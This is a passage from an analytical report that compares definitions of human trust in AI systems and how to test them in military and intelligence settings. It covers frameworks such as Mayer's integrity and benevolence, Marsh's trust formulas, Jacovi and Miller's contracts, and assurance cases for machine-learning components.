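Mayer and colleagues define integrity as keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, because people can be consistently selfish. Ashoori and Weisz repeat an objection from other researchers that nobody has explained what it would mean for a machine to act with integrity. Lee and See replace integrity with process, which concerns whether the machine's algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals. Process is easier to test but leaves out most of the moral content. Razin and Alexander keep more of it in structural trust, the expectation that the trustee will follow laws and norms the trustor accepts. Software can follow these without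 holding any principles. A tester can check, for example, whether an agent stays within its permissions or whether a sorter uses data that the law forbids it to use.

Benevolence is the hardest to apply. Mayer and colleagues use the word to mean that the trustee wants to do the trustor good, apart from any selfish profit motive, as a mentor might want to help a junior colleague. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers. They therefore consider, under "purpose", whether people are using the machine as its designers intended. If a company built the sorter to find new buildings for insurers, it might be accurate and lawful but still have the wrong purpose for an analyst looking for missile launchers.

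Questions about benevolence make more sense when they concern the supplier, but Mayer and colleagues' wording is still too strict for a for-profit company. Razin and Alexander require only that the trustee support or share the trustor's goal, which a contractor can do.

Testers may still want to ask users whether a system seems to mean well. Lee and See note that people may attribute intentions to machines with human characteristics such as speech. A user's answer that a chat assistant "wants to help" gives no evidence about the assistant's motives, but it may reveal a belief that user training needs to correct.

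People can also form beliefs about a system's purpose before they have any evidence of its performance. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read what an automated system was for began with high trust in its purpose. Trust measured just after a persuasive briefing may therefore reflect the briefing more than the system.

### Sandia's "Trust Us" model

In *Trust Us*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) try to combine the attitude and intention definitions. They rename the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the intention. In their model, a person compares the gains and losses she expects if she uses the AI with those she expects if she does not. They call the latter "perceived risk". She then makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to be vulnerable to the AI.

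Their example is a driver whose navigation system suggests leaving the interstate. If an accident has blocked every lane and the system forecasts traffic well, she should follow it. If she left home in good time and the system is out of date, she should stay on her usual route. An accurate view of the system is not enough for a good decision, because she could see its faults accurately and still wrongly follow it if she has too little confidence in her own ability to navigate.

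Wisniewski and colleagues call a decision to trust or distrust an AI appropriate when actual results with and without the AI would support it. The four possible outcomes are appropriate trust, inappropriate trust, appropriate distrust and inappropriate distrust. The analyst has a low opinion of the aid but expects to do even worse without it, so in this model she decides to trust it. Her decision is appropriate if the aid actually gives better results than order of arrival.

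That verdict depends on how the tester classifies workload. In their model, Wisniewski and colleagues include a person's sense of her workload in perceived risk, which would make overload one of the analyst's reasons for trusting. They also list workload among the external factors that can stop people from using a system they intend to trust, and they want researchers to control for it before treating use as a measure of trust. If the analyst's overload is an external factor, her use of the aid does not show that she trusts it.

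The model also departs from one of the definitions it is supposed to combine. For Mayer and colleagues, perceptions of the trustee lead to willingness, and the trustor weighs that willingness against perceived risk before she acts. For Wisniewski and colleagues, the weighing comes earlier and produces the willingness, so the analyst can trust the aid in their model when she does not by Mayer and colleagues' definition. "Trust Us" is better understood as another definition than as a reconciliation of the first two. Its main advantage is that a tester who follows it has to find out what would happen without the aid.

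### Trust between teammates

So far, this section has used a single shift to judge whether a person trusts a system, or at least to identify what the answer depends on. The National Academies committee objects that trust in a team develops over many interactions. It draws on a model by Chiou and Lee (2021), in which a person and an automated agent make a series of decisions together and the outcomes affect how much the person trusts the agent later.

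Mayer and colleagues also expected trust to change, as good and bad outcomes altered how the trustor saw the trustee. The committee's more distinctive point is that teammates may not share a goal, although most research assumes they do. A system with more information than the people on the ground might recommend something that looks wrong to them, and they might distrust it even though it performs well.

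Chiou and Lee set out each situation as a table of the choices open to both parties and the outcome of each combination. They use these tables to show that calibrated trust makes no difference when the person's and the system's performance is highly correlated. If the analyst and the aid miss the same images, she gains nothing by knowing when to overrule it. The tables can also show when it makes sense for a person to rely on a system that does a task worse than she would, because doing so frees her for something more important. The analyst could therefore be right to use the aid even if she could sort the images better herself.

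The committee wants researchers to measure cooperation as well as reliance. One example is a "strain test", which a teammate passes by giving up something, such as time, to help. A colleague can do this by staying late, but the test is hard to apply to an image sorter because it has no interests to sacrifice.

The committee also sees merit in measuring distrust separately from trust. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that a person who distrusts a system refuses to be vulnerable to it because she believes it may not act in her interest, while someone who lacks trust may be undecided. By that definition, the overloaded analyst doesn't distrust the aid, because she accepts the vulnerability and thinks the aid is incompetent, not hostile. Tielman and colleagues also want to study trust in both directions, including an AI agent's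 assessment of its human teammates.

Much of this is still a research agenda, and the committee presents many of its claims as its own judgment. For a sorter that only orders a queue, repeated measurements of the analyst's attitude may capture most of what matters. The relational account is more useful for agents that work for hours, take new instructions and must adjust when goals change.

### Choosing a definition

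| What counts as trust | Does the overloaded analyst trust the aid? | What a tester has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to be vulnerable | No, she lacks a better alternative | What she is willing to hand over, separately from what she does |
| An attitude that the aid will help | Only a little | Her expectations about a stated goal |
| The act of relying | Yes | Her use of the aid |
| A state that gives the aid power over her goals | Yes, if she chose to hand it over | The handover, and whether she believes she could do better alone |
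| A decision that weighs the aid against the alternative ("Trust Us") | Yes, if workload counts as part of perceived risk | Her expectations, her decision, and actual results with and without the aid |
| A relationship that develops over time | One shift is too short to tell | Repeated interactions, including what happens when goals conflict |

The attitude definition is the best default for an operator's trust. It keeps trust separate from workload, so a tester can compare what the operator thinks of the aid with how much she uses it. An office that saw only an analyst's usage log might conclude that she was satisfied with the aid. If it also knew that she distrusted the aid, it could see that she needed a better one or another analyst to share the queue. Developers need the same information when they decide whether to change the training, the interface or the model.

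Defining trust as willingness to be vulnerable is more useful for a decision not yet made, such as whether a commander would take a system on a mission. This definition also suits trust in a supplier, because a company plainly acts with volition.

Recorded use is the practical measure for monitoring a system in service, when nobody can interview every user. Calling this measure "reliance" is clearer than calling it "trust", because use can rise during a busy month even if trust does not.

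Razin and Alexander's definition fits a decision to give software a task that staff already do, because the staff's performance provides the comparison. The Sandia model suits an experiment where the tester can run the task with and without the aid. A relational definition is worth the extra effort when a person and an agent will work together for months and the agent can affect what the person does next.

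## Definitions that include the task, the conditions or the grounds for trust

Some writers define trust to include the task, the conditions and the person's reasons for trusting. Saying only that an analyst trusts her image sorter leaves all three out, and her reasons might be a year of test results or her supervisor's good opinion of the product. Including them gives a tester more to check than defining trust as only an attitude or intention.

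### The task, the conditions and the goal

The political scientist Russell Hardin wrote that trust is generally a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The statement "the analysts trust the aid" is therefore incomplete, because it omits what they trust the aid to do.

A definition of trust needs to name the conditions as well as the task when, as with Patriot, the same task is much riskier in some conditions than in others. In *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate philosophy thesis at Stanford, Kearns (2022) describes lending his car to an English friend who had just earned an American licence in a quiet suburb. The friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive the car alone, but only near home. The three-part relation "A trusts B to do X" can't express this limit, so Kearns adds "in context C" as a fourth part.

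One objection is that the context could go into the task, as in "driving in the city at night". Kearns replies that this works for some conditions but sounds odd for others, such as what the trustor believes about the driver. In a written requirement, it hardly matters whether "in snow" appears under the task or the conditions, as long as it appears. A separate heading for conditions is still useful because a reviewer will notice if it is blank.

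Kearns's limit on what counts as context matters more. He holds that the trustor is the final authority on whether she trusts, so the context contains only facts about her and what she believes about the trustee, the task and the trustee's record elsewhere. Snow is part of the analyst's context if she believes that it makes the aid less reliable. If an enemy is feeding the aid altered images without her knowledge, the tampering is not part of her context, even though it may ruin the results.

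That is reasonable in an account of someone's state of mind, but an official who authorises the aid needs to know the actual conditions. A written definition therefore needs separate entries for the conditions in which the evidence about the system holds and for what its users know about those conditions. If developers tested the aid only on high-resolution images and nobody told the analyst, she could over-rely on it even if her reasoning was sound.

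In *Trust Theory* (2010), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study trust in cognitive science and computing, describe trust as a relation with five parts: the trustor, the trustee, the context, the task and the trustor's goal. An aid can do its task without serving the trustor's goal. For example, it might perfectly rank images by how many vehicles they show, while the analyst's goal is to find a single hidden launcher. The aid would still meet a definition that states only the task.

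Kearns also requires the trustor to treat what the trustee does as a means to one of her ends. He imagines an aide who is certain that a despot will invade a neighbouring country and has lost the habit of questioning him. The aide dreads the invasion, so Kearns thinks it would be wrong to say that the aide trusts the despot to invade.

His other requirement is an "unquestioning attitude", which he adapts from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't keep wondering whether it will hold, so she is free to think about the climb. This part of the definition is worrying for military systems, because the Patriot units' unquestioning trust in their system might count as proper trust. Kearns could answer that the attitude applies only within a context, so a crew should start asking questions again once conditions change. But people who have stopped asking questions are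 less likely to notice the change. Anyone who borrows his definition should list the signs that tell an operator she has left the context, and should not count her spot checks as a failure of trust.

### Marsh's formulas

A definition with several parts must also specify how they combine. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, combined them arithmetically. He wanted rules simple enough to build into software agents that must decide whether to cooperate with one another, and he offered them as a tool for discussing trust clearly, not as a final definition of it.

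Marsh distinguishes a person's general trust in someone from her situational trust, which concerns a particular occasion. He would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. Both kinds of trust run from −1, which is complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He leaves out +1 because it would mean blind trust, and he thinks that someone who trusts blindly has not considered the matter at all. The formula is:

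situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility is what the trustor stands to gain. Importance is how much the situation matters to her, which can differ from what she gains. For example, the same sum of money matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire. General trust is an estimate based on her past experience with the trustee.

The trustor cooperates if her situational trust is above a threshold. In the form usually quoted from the thesis, the threshold is:

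threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

Suppose the analyst is deciding whether to work down the aid's list. She puts the importance of the shift at 0.9, the utility of using the aid at 0.8, her general trust in it at 0.5 and its competence at 0.8. Her situational trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.36. If she puts the risk at 0.3, the threshold is about 0.21, so she uses the list. If she puts it at 0.6, the threshold is about 0.42, so she doesn't. Only the risk has changed. That much matches common sense and is a good reason to include the stakes in a definition.

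The numbers themselves deserve much less respect. eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter from Marsh's later textbook, gives a threshold that divides risk by competence alone. The choice between the two versions can decide the outcome:

| Perceived risk | Situational trust | Threshold with general trust in the divisor | Threshold with competence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.21: use the list | 0.34: use the list |
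| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.28: use the list | 0.45: don't use it |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.42: don't use it | 0.68: don't use it |

For any risk between 0.32 and 0.52, the two versions imply opposite advice for this analyst, and no fact about her or the aid can show which version is right.

Importance multiplies both the situational trust and the threshold, so it cancels out. As long as the importance is above zero, the analyst gets the same verdict in either version whether she calls the shift trivial or vital. Marsh added importance because he thought utility alone left out something people care about. He did notice that at zero importance both values fall to zero and the agent always cooperates, which he admitted was not necessarily a good thing.

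The trustor's temperament also affects the answer. Marsh lets an optimist estimate general trust from her best experiences, a pessimist from her worst and a more even-handed person from the average. If three analysts of these temperaments have each had past dealings with the aid rated 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the optimist arrives at 0.8, the even-handed one at the 0.5 used above and the pessimist at 0.2. The pessimist's situational trust is then 0.14, so she refuses the list even at the lower risk.

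Multiplication also causes problems with negative values. If the analyst distrusts the aid and expects to lose by using it, the two negatives produce a positive number. Marsh calls this behaviour Machiavellian and says there may be other ways to handle such cases.

The calculation cannot show that the aid is trustworthy, because every input is the analyst's own judgement. It also cannot show whether 0.36 is high or low, because nobody has tied the scale to anything observable. Nor does it predict what a real analyst would do. Marsh tested his rules on simple software agents, and the calculation assumes that the trustor is free to refuse, which an analyst under orders is not. He informally describes situational trust as a weighted probability that the trustor will act as if she trusts. Even on that reading, 0.36 is not the chance that the aid will find the launcher, though someone reading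 a briefing slide in a hurry might well mistake it for that.

A definition could borrow the idea of a threshold without the decimals, by stating how much evidence is enough at each level of risk.

NIST, the US standards body, proposed a formula for user trust in its 2021 draft report IR 8332, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*. In the formula, a user's trust in a system depends on their general readiness to trust and on how trustworthy they perceive the system to be in a given context. Perceived trustworthiness includes nine technical characteristics, such as accuracy, security and explainability, whose weights vary with the context. For example, accuracy matters more when software diagnoses a patient than when it suggests a song.

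Like Marsh's, this is a formula for perceptions, and it leaves someone else to choose the weights. Its useful contribution to a written definition is the requirement to state how much each characteristic matters for this use. A contract shouldn't cite the draft as a NIST standard. NIST's later risk management framework describes the characteristics of trustworthy systems but doesn't give a formula for a person's trust in them.

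### Trust in a stated contract

None of these definitions requires the trustor to have good reasons for trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) adds that requirement in two steps.

Jacovi and Miller call a specified behaviour that the user expects from a system a "contract". A user trusts a model to keep a contract if she thinks it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. If she sees no risk, trust isn't involved. They insist that any discussion of trust in AI must make the contract explicit, including its context. A medical classifier may do well on cases like those in its training data and badly on others, although "classify this sample" seems to be the same contract each time.

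They show why the wording matters with the example of a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that the model is right more often about one recognisable group of cases than about the rest, a user can now trust it on that group, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. An image aid with poor average accuracy could likewise be worth trusting over open desert, if the contract covers only open desert.

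A contract in this sense can cover privacy, security or fairness as well as accuracy. It is separate from the legal contract with the supplier, which could guarantee that the aid is available 99 per cent of the time without covering how many launchers it may miss. Jacovi and Miller want developers to state which contracts their models maintain, so that users don't assume the models maintain others.

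They then distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a person's trust is warranted if the model's ability to do so causes the trust. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. A developer with a large budget may produce both a good interface and a good model, so the two often occur together. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, this user's trust would not change, so it is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

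According to Jacovi and Miller, sociologists usually consider trust between people justified if the other person did not betray it. The causal definition is stricter because it depends on why the person trusts. An analyst might trust a good aid because she likes its maps, for example, and that trust would not adjust if an update made the model worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as hers is while the aid stays good. Appropriate trust could be enough for an office that only wants the aid used sensibly this month, but one that expects to replace the model every few months needs warranted trust, because only warranted trust will change when the model does.

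Jacovi and Miller say that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust, but the two can differ. Suppose the aid finds 45 of every 60 important images in some region, and after watching it work the analyst believes it finds 55. Its performance caused her trust, and she would trust it less if it got worse. Her trust is warranted under their definition, but it is too high. A written definition should cover both whether the evidence caused the trust and whether the trust matches the evidence.

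This definition suggests a way to test how much of a person's trust is warranted. A tester measures her trust, changes how well the system actually performs, and measures her trust again. The more her trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

In intelligence work this test could give the wrong answer, because the analyst may never see what a worse aid misses. Her trust then won't change, and the tester will conclude that it was unwarranted. But she may have trusted the aid because of an honest test report. If the aid had been worse, the report would have shown worse results and she would have trusted it less. That satisfies the definition, which requires only that changing the capability could in theory change the trust. To test her fairly, someone would have to rerun the trials on the weakened aid and show her the new report.

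The example also shows why a definition should include how evidence reaches the trustor. Jacovi and Miller describe two kinds of grounds for trust. One is the system's reasoning, if the user can understand it and it matches her idea of good reasoning. The other is the system's behaviour, seen in use, in tests or through an expert's opinion. Trust based on tests is trust in the tests themselves, and it is justified only if the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet. The trials of Patriot before 2003 did not meet that condition. A definition that follows Jacovi and Miller would therefore state the contract, the evidence that should make the trustor believe the system will fulfil it, and how that evidence reaches her.

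*Trust in AI* (2022) scores a model by an official's subjective likelihood that it will succeed on a stated contract, given evidence about its behaviour. Officials would then combine this score with an analysis of risks and consequences to decide how closely people should be involved, from full human control to full independence for the model. The score is easier to defend than Marsh's number because it can be checked against outcomes. If an official gives a likelihood of 0.9 to many contracts, the models should succeed on about nine in ten of them. Few defence offices will assess enough systems to run this check properly, and it is impossible where nobody learns the right answers.

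### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think all this work is misdirected because only people can be trusted. The argument usually starts with Annette Baier, who in 1986 distinguished trust from mere reliance. We may reasonably feel betrayed when someone we trusted lets us down, but only disappointed when we merely relied on that person, or on an object such as a stool.

Mark Ryan argued in his 2020 paper *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but not trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot be held responsible for what it does. In his view, trust belongs with the people and organisations that build and use the system.

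Jacovi and Miller reply that "reliance" is the wrong word for people's attitude to AI, because people do attribute intentions to it. This is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't answer Ryan. A user may feel betrayed by a chat assistant because she is mistaken about what it is, so her feeling doesn't show that it owed her anything.

Kearns replies differently, using an example to argue that machines can be trusted too. He imagines waiting at a junction opposite a Tesla with a tinted windscreen and its indicator on. He drives across, expecting it to turn. If a person is driving the Tesla, he has trusted the driver. If the car is driving itself, Baier's distinction seems to imply that he has only relied on it. Kearns finds this hard to accept, because he did and thought exactly the same in both cases.

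His example shows that the two attitudes can feel the same. A follower of Baier could answer that people are often wrong about what they are dealing with, and that the difference appears after a crash, when it makes sense to blame a driver but not a circuit. Kearns's better argument may be that some devices are so involved in what we do that "reliance" is too weak a word. He says he trusts his phone to keep his photos, without imagining that it wishes him well.

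For many military systems, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jacovi and Miller limit their definition of trust to automation to which the user attributes intent, and they call the rest reliance. Both they and Ryan would say that an analyst who regards her sorter as a filter with a score attached is relying on it. The two sides disagree mainly about systems that talk or that act on their own for long periods.

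An office that sided with Ryan would remove "trust" from every line about the system and keep it for lines about people, such as the supplier, the test team and the commander who authorised the use. This would help because each of those lines would name someone who can answer for a failure. It would also eliminate most survey questions about whether the software means well. But Baier's "reliance" includes an expectation as well as an act, so the office would still need a word for what the analyst thinks of the aid, separate from whether she uses it. It could use "confidence" for this and leave most of the tests the same.

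In a 2018 article on the difficulty of trusting autonomous weapons, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguished trust based on reliability and predictability from the trust that soldiers have in one another. That second kind of trust depends on knowing a comrade's values, beliefs and dispositions, which helps a soldier anticipate what the comrade will do in a situation neither of them has met. A weapon given wide freedom to act will meet situations that nobody tested, so a good record in trials is not enough to justify trusting it, and soldiers have no comparable knowledge of the machine to help them anticipate what it will do.

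Someone could object that soldiers also misjudge one another, and that enough varied testing might do better than a hunch about character. Even so, the argument is right that a reliability figure doesn't show how a weapon will behave in conditions outside its tests. A definition that addressed this would say what the weapon must do in those conditions, such as hold fire and ask, and who decides when they apply. If nobody could specify this, the weapon should have less freedom to act.

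### Operators as animal handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that armed forces treat the people who operate opaque, autonomous systems as handlers instead of users. He models this role on the soldier who works with a combat assault dog. Nobody can see into the dog's mind, and it may ignore an order, but a handler who has worked with it for years has a sense of when it is likely to misbehave.

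Wood rejects a single scale of trustworthiness. He takes four aspects of trust from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use trust words to mean that someone is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A system can have some of these qualities and lack others. A targeting system that strikes every enemy vehicle it finds is capable and reliable, but it is not ethical if it takes no account of nearby civilians. Another may strike less often because its designers built in restraint. Trust also depends on the mission. Wood suggests that a peacekeeping force could find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy while a regular unit fighting an enemy of equal strength trusts the same drone.

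Wood also argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why the animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders also sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what it is. Wood would therefore involve handlers while developers are still training the system. The handlers would find out what data it was trained on and what mistakes it made, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether it was lawful to let the system act, and would halt a strike that endangered too many civilians. Afterwards, handlers would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

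The pet example is not enough to support Wood's proposal. He grants in a note that trust from familiarity may not bring predictability, and that owners are not always successful at predicting their animals' behaviour. Trust that grows with familiarity without any improvement in prediction is what Jacovi and Miller call unwarranted. Trying to break the system is a much better part of the proposal, because it exposes the handler to real failures and lets her adjust her trust in response.

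Wood lists several limits to the comparison. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, while a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. An enemy can also poison the data a system learns from. Soldiers can grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the vehicle that carries it as expendable, though he expects balancing bonding and detachment to remain a problem.

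He thinks the approach would also settle who is responsible, because the handler answers for the system as a dog handler answers for the dog. That seems fair if the handler took part in the training, had time to intervene and had the authority to refuse. Otherwise, she could be blamed for decisions that others made.

Wood calls his account a sketch and reports no trial comparing handlers with ordinary operators. If an office adopted his account, its written definition would replace "any qualified operator" as the trustor with a named handler, or at least with someone who has a stated amount of experience with the system, including its failures. The definition would treat reliability, capability and ethical restraint as separate requirements. It would also list what the handler may refuse to do and require new preparation whenever the system changed.

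That last requirement would take time, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models leaves little of it. Military handlers are also unlikely to have sat in on a company's training runs. A dog handler may keep the same dog for years, but an operator whose model changes every few months would have to start again each time or rely on familiarity with a model that has been replaced.

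## Writing a definition for one operational context

An office that wants a usable definition of trust has to specify the particulars of one operational context. The nine entries below, taken in order, would cover most of them. The list combines published frameworks with definitions that psychologists and philosophers have proposed. It is not an established standard, and an office could reasonably merge some entries or add others.

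1. The trustor, meaning the person or body that will rely on the system.
2. The system and its version, including its settings and the data it draws on.
3. The task, in words that a tester could check.
4. The act that counts as reliance, such as skipping a check.
5. The operating conditions in which the definition applies, and those it excludes.
6. The adversary, and what it can do to the system.
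7. The cost of each kind of error.
8. The evidence that would justify relying on the system.
9. The date or event that ends the definition's validity.

The order matters because later entries depend on earlier ones. The consequences of a mistake depend on what the trustor will do with the output, and how much evidence is enough depends on those consequences.

### What goes wrong when an entry is missing

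If the definition does not name the trustor, the office may collect evidence that suits someone else. *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments* (Slingerland and Perry, 2021), written for the Aerospace Corporation, defines familiarity as how often a user can accurately and confidently predict what an AI system will do in service. Its example is the Aegis Combat System, which runs continuously so that operators can compare its output with their own decisions and learn when to take over. An operator who has done this for a year is a different trustor from one who joined the ship last week. The trustor entry should therefore give the user's training and experience as well as the job title.

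If the definition leaves out the version, evidence about an old version can be mistaken for evidence about the new one whenever the supplier updates the product. Even a version number may not identify everything that affects the output. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, points out that a model that looks up documents can confidently produce bad answers because the documents are stale or someone has poisoned them. This could happen even if the model is the same one that passed the tests. The customer may also know little about the system's components. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) quotes a description of data provenance, or where a system's data came from, as the "biggest issue" for AI that outside companies supply.

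A vague task lets success at one job count as evidence for another. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that 20 soldiers using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, and notes that such systems can help with much more than targeting. That result is not evidence about logistics planning, and it concerns staffing more than accuracy. People can also misstate a single task. Slingerland and Perry imagine a satellite told to collect as many images as possible. Because its instructions omit each image's priority, the satellite skips images far from where it is pointing.

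An overall trust score doesn't show how well a model will do a particular job. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, gives language models a weighted score for character, competence and control, the qualities by which he says military leaders judge subordinates. This score might help a headquarters decide which model to try. But the jobs he lists include summarising orders and simulating an enemy in a wargame, and a model could do one well and the other badly.

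Without a stated act of reliance, two people can use the same output very differently and both appear to follow the rules. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI-written battle plans in an Air Force experiment contained subtle errors, such as failing to include the right sensor for the weather. A staff officer who treats the plan as a draft might catch the mistake, but one who forwards it after a quick read probably won't. The contributor to The Cipher Brief wants organisations to specify what a reviewer must verify and which decisions nobody may fully delegate. The act of reliance also affects how much evidence the office needs. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), a conference talk about naval imaging, described assurance that becomes stricter as people move from approving each action to supervising the system.

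Operating conditions are perhaps the most dangerous entry to leave out, because a system may give no sign that it is operating outside them. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that did well at recognising a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers changed the sensor and the angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions may do better, but a single average would still not show how accuracy varies with conditions.

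*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) shows how precise this entry can be. The software it describes looks for wildfires in satellite images of Oregon. A table lists what is in scope, including rainforest, farmland, towns, grassland and every level of cloud cover, and excludes deserts, the sea, night-time and fires less than 30 metres across.

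Tests in bad weather won't show what an enemy can do on purpose. Slingerland and Perry mention an object covered in material whose texture confuses a target-recognition program, and a cybersecurity filter that learned from network traffic in autumn 2020 and became less effective as attackers changed tactics. The entry on the adversary should list what the definition assumes the enemy can do, such as use camouflage or tamper with training data, and what it assumes the enemy can't do. For a program that drafts routine staff papers, "none expected" may be reasonable, and writing it down lets a reviewer challenge it.

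If the definition doesn't say how serious each kind of error is, whoever sets the system's alert threshold will decide how many misses to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms, and that person may be an engineer at the supplier. Hawkins and colleagues treat false alarms as a hazard because they can send fire crews to the wrong place and might lead annoyed operators to ignore genuine alerts or turn the system off. They capped false alarms at 52 a month, the average for an existing fire alert service. But that average covered the whole United States, so the cap would allow Oregon alone as many false alarms as the entire country already had. A limit on errors needs a unit, such as false alarms per thousand images.

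When a definition doesn't say what evidence it requires, people tend to use whatever evidence exists. In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, announced a pilot to accredit computer vision models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the pilot aimed to set a government standard for the models' robustness and reliability. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), the agency now invites companies into a 90-day accreditation process, and accredited models count as vetted for operational use. Accreditation could supply some of the evidence for a definition, but probably not all of it, because "operational use" covers many contexts. NGA says that military users can reach its computer vision tools through Maven and another platform, and that its models can run on others.

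If a definition has no end date, a system's passing result may stay on file after it is no longer valid. *E-LENS* (2025), a study of AI ethics assurance, notes that machine learning development is iterative, so the people responsible must keep updating the evidence as datasets and performance change. The contributor to The Cipher Brief asks for clear thresholds at which an organisation would pause, update, restrict or remove a tool. A calendar date is still useful alongside these thresholds, because an event such as a change in enemy tactics may go unnoticed.

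### Turning the entries into claims

The nine entries describe what the trustor would be trusting, but somebody still has to show that the system deserves it. Tate divides trustworthiness into three criteria:

- When people employ the system correctly, it will dependably do well what it is intended to do.
- When people employ it correctly, it will dependably not do undesirable things.
- The people it is intended to work with will dependably employ it correctly.

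A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. An image aid could find nearly every missile launcher and still mark an image as empty because the file was too damaged to read. Tate's example for the criterion about correct use is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so he says the car can't be trustworthy, however well its software drives the rest of the time.

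The official who authorises a system also has to know that it is trustworthy. Tate compares machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. To get assurance in Tate's sense, the office has to determine whose confidence it needs, how much confidence the stakes require, and how much the evidence supports.

Engineers often use an assurance case, in which they state a claim about the system, divide it into narrower claims, and continue until evidence can support each one directly. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a 2021 paper with a template for such cases, treats "acceptably safe" as too vague for the top claim and replaces it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. The template also calls for an argument that meeting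 those requirements would make the system safe enough. Without that argument, a developer could satisfy the top claim by choosing easy requirements.

The claim an organization should make about a system depends on its role. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a component's supplier claims that the component has certain safety properties. The system's manufacturer claims that the whole system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and its operator claims that it is acceptably safe as the operator actually uses it. The manufacturer can build on the supplier's case. The developer of an image aid, for example, might show that it finds 90 per cent of launchers in a test set. An intelligence office can use that result, but it still has to show that its own analysts can safely act on the aid's output.

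Hawkins and colleagues present their wildfire study as the first fully developed safety case for a machine learning component. They state the system's safety requirements and operating context alongside the top claim, as well as the assumption that an earlier safety review had identified the right requirements. One requirement was to find 95 per cent of fires, the rate the existing alert service achieved.

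Setting out the argument this openly lets other people check it. In an internal test on 1,000 image tiles, the wildfire model produced eight misses, which Hawkins and colleagues report as finding 99.2 per cent of visible fires. That figure is right only if every tile contained a fire, since a tile without one can't produce a miss. If half the tiles had contained fires, the figure would have been 98.4 per cent, which would still have met the requirement. The model would have failed only if fewer than 160 tiles contained a fire. For a rarer target, the same mistake could easily decide whether a model appears to meet its requirement.

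Powell and Oswald adapt the assurance case for British national security bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers. Supplier and customer would ideally fill in a "system card" together, and the completed card would be the assurance case. The card covers the mission and legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, ethical considerations, and requirements that people must revisit over time. They based the framework on interviews with 28 people and a workshop with 11 industry representatives, and illustrated it with hypothetical cases. They say it needs trials on real cases. Finding people to do the assurance work may also be difficult. techUK, a trade association, summarises a report that found skills gaps and unclear regulatory guidance holding back the supply of AI assurance in British defence and security.

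### Rating how well people know a system's performance

An official with a long assurance case to read might like a quick way to see how complete the evidence is. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, offer one. The model comes mainly from Sandia National Laboratories. After identifying the user and the task, an expert who knows the system gives it a level from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

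- Performance characterisation is how well people know what the system can do on the task.
- Bias and robustness quantification is how thoroughly they have measured its systematic errors and its stability when the data or conditions change.
- Transparency is how well users can understand and predict its output.
- Safety and security cover harm that the system might cause and attacks on the system itself.
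- Usability is how well the interface, documentation and training suit the user.

Level 1 means nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps users calibrate their trust. Level 2 requires basic steps, level 3 systematic analysis, and level 4 comprehensive work that also considers the person and the AI as a team. For performance, level 2 means someone has measured the system on a similar task. Level 3 requires a systematic evaluation on the actual task, with at least one estimate of uncertainty. A system receives a level only if it meets every criterion for that level. *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* (Steinmetz, 2024), an earlier poster, had seven dimensions in its scale because it separated bias from robustness and safety from security.

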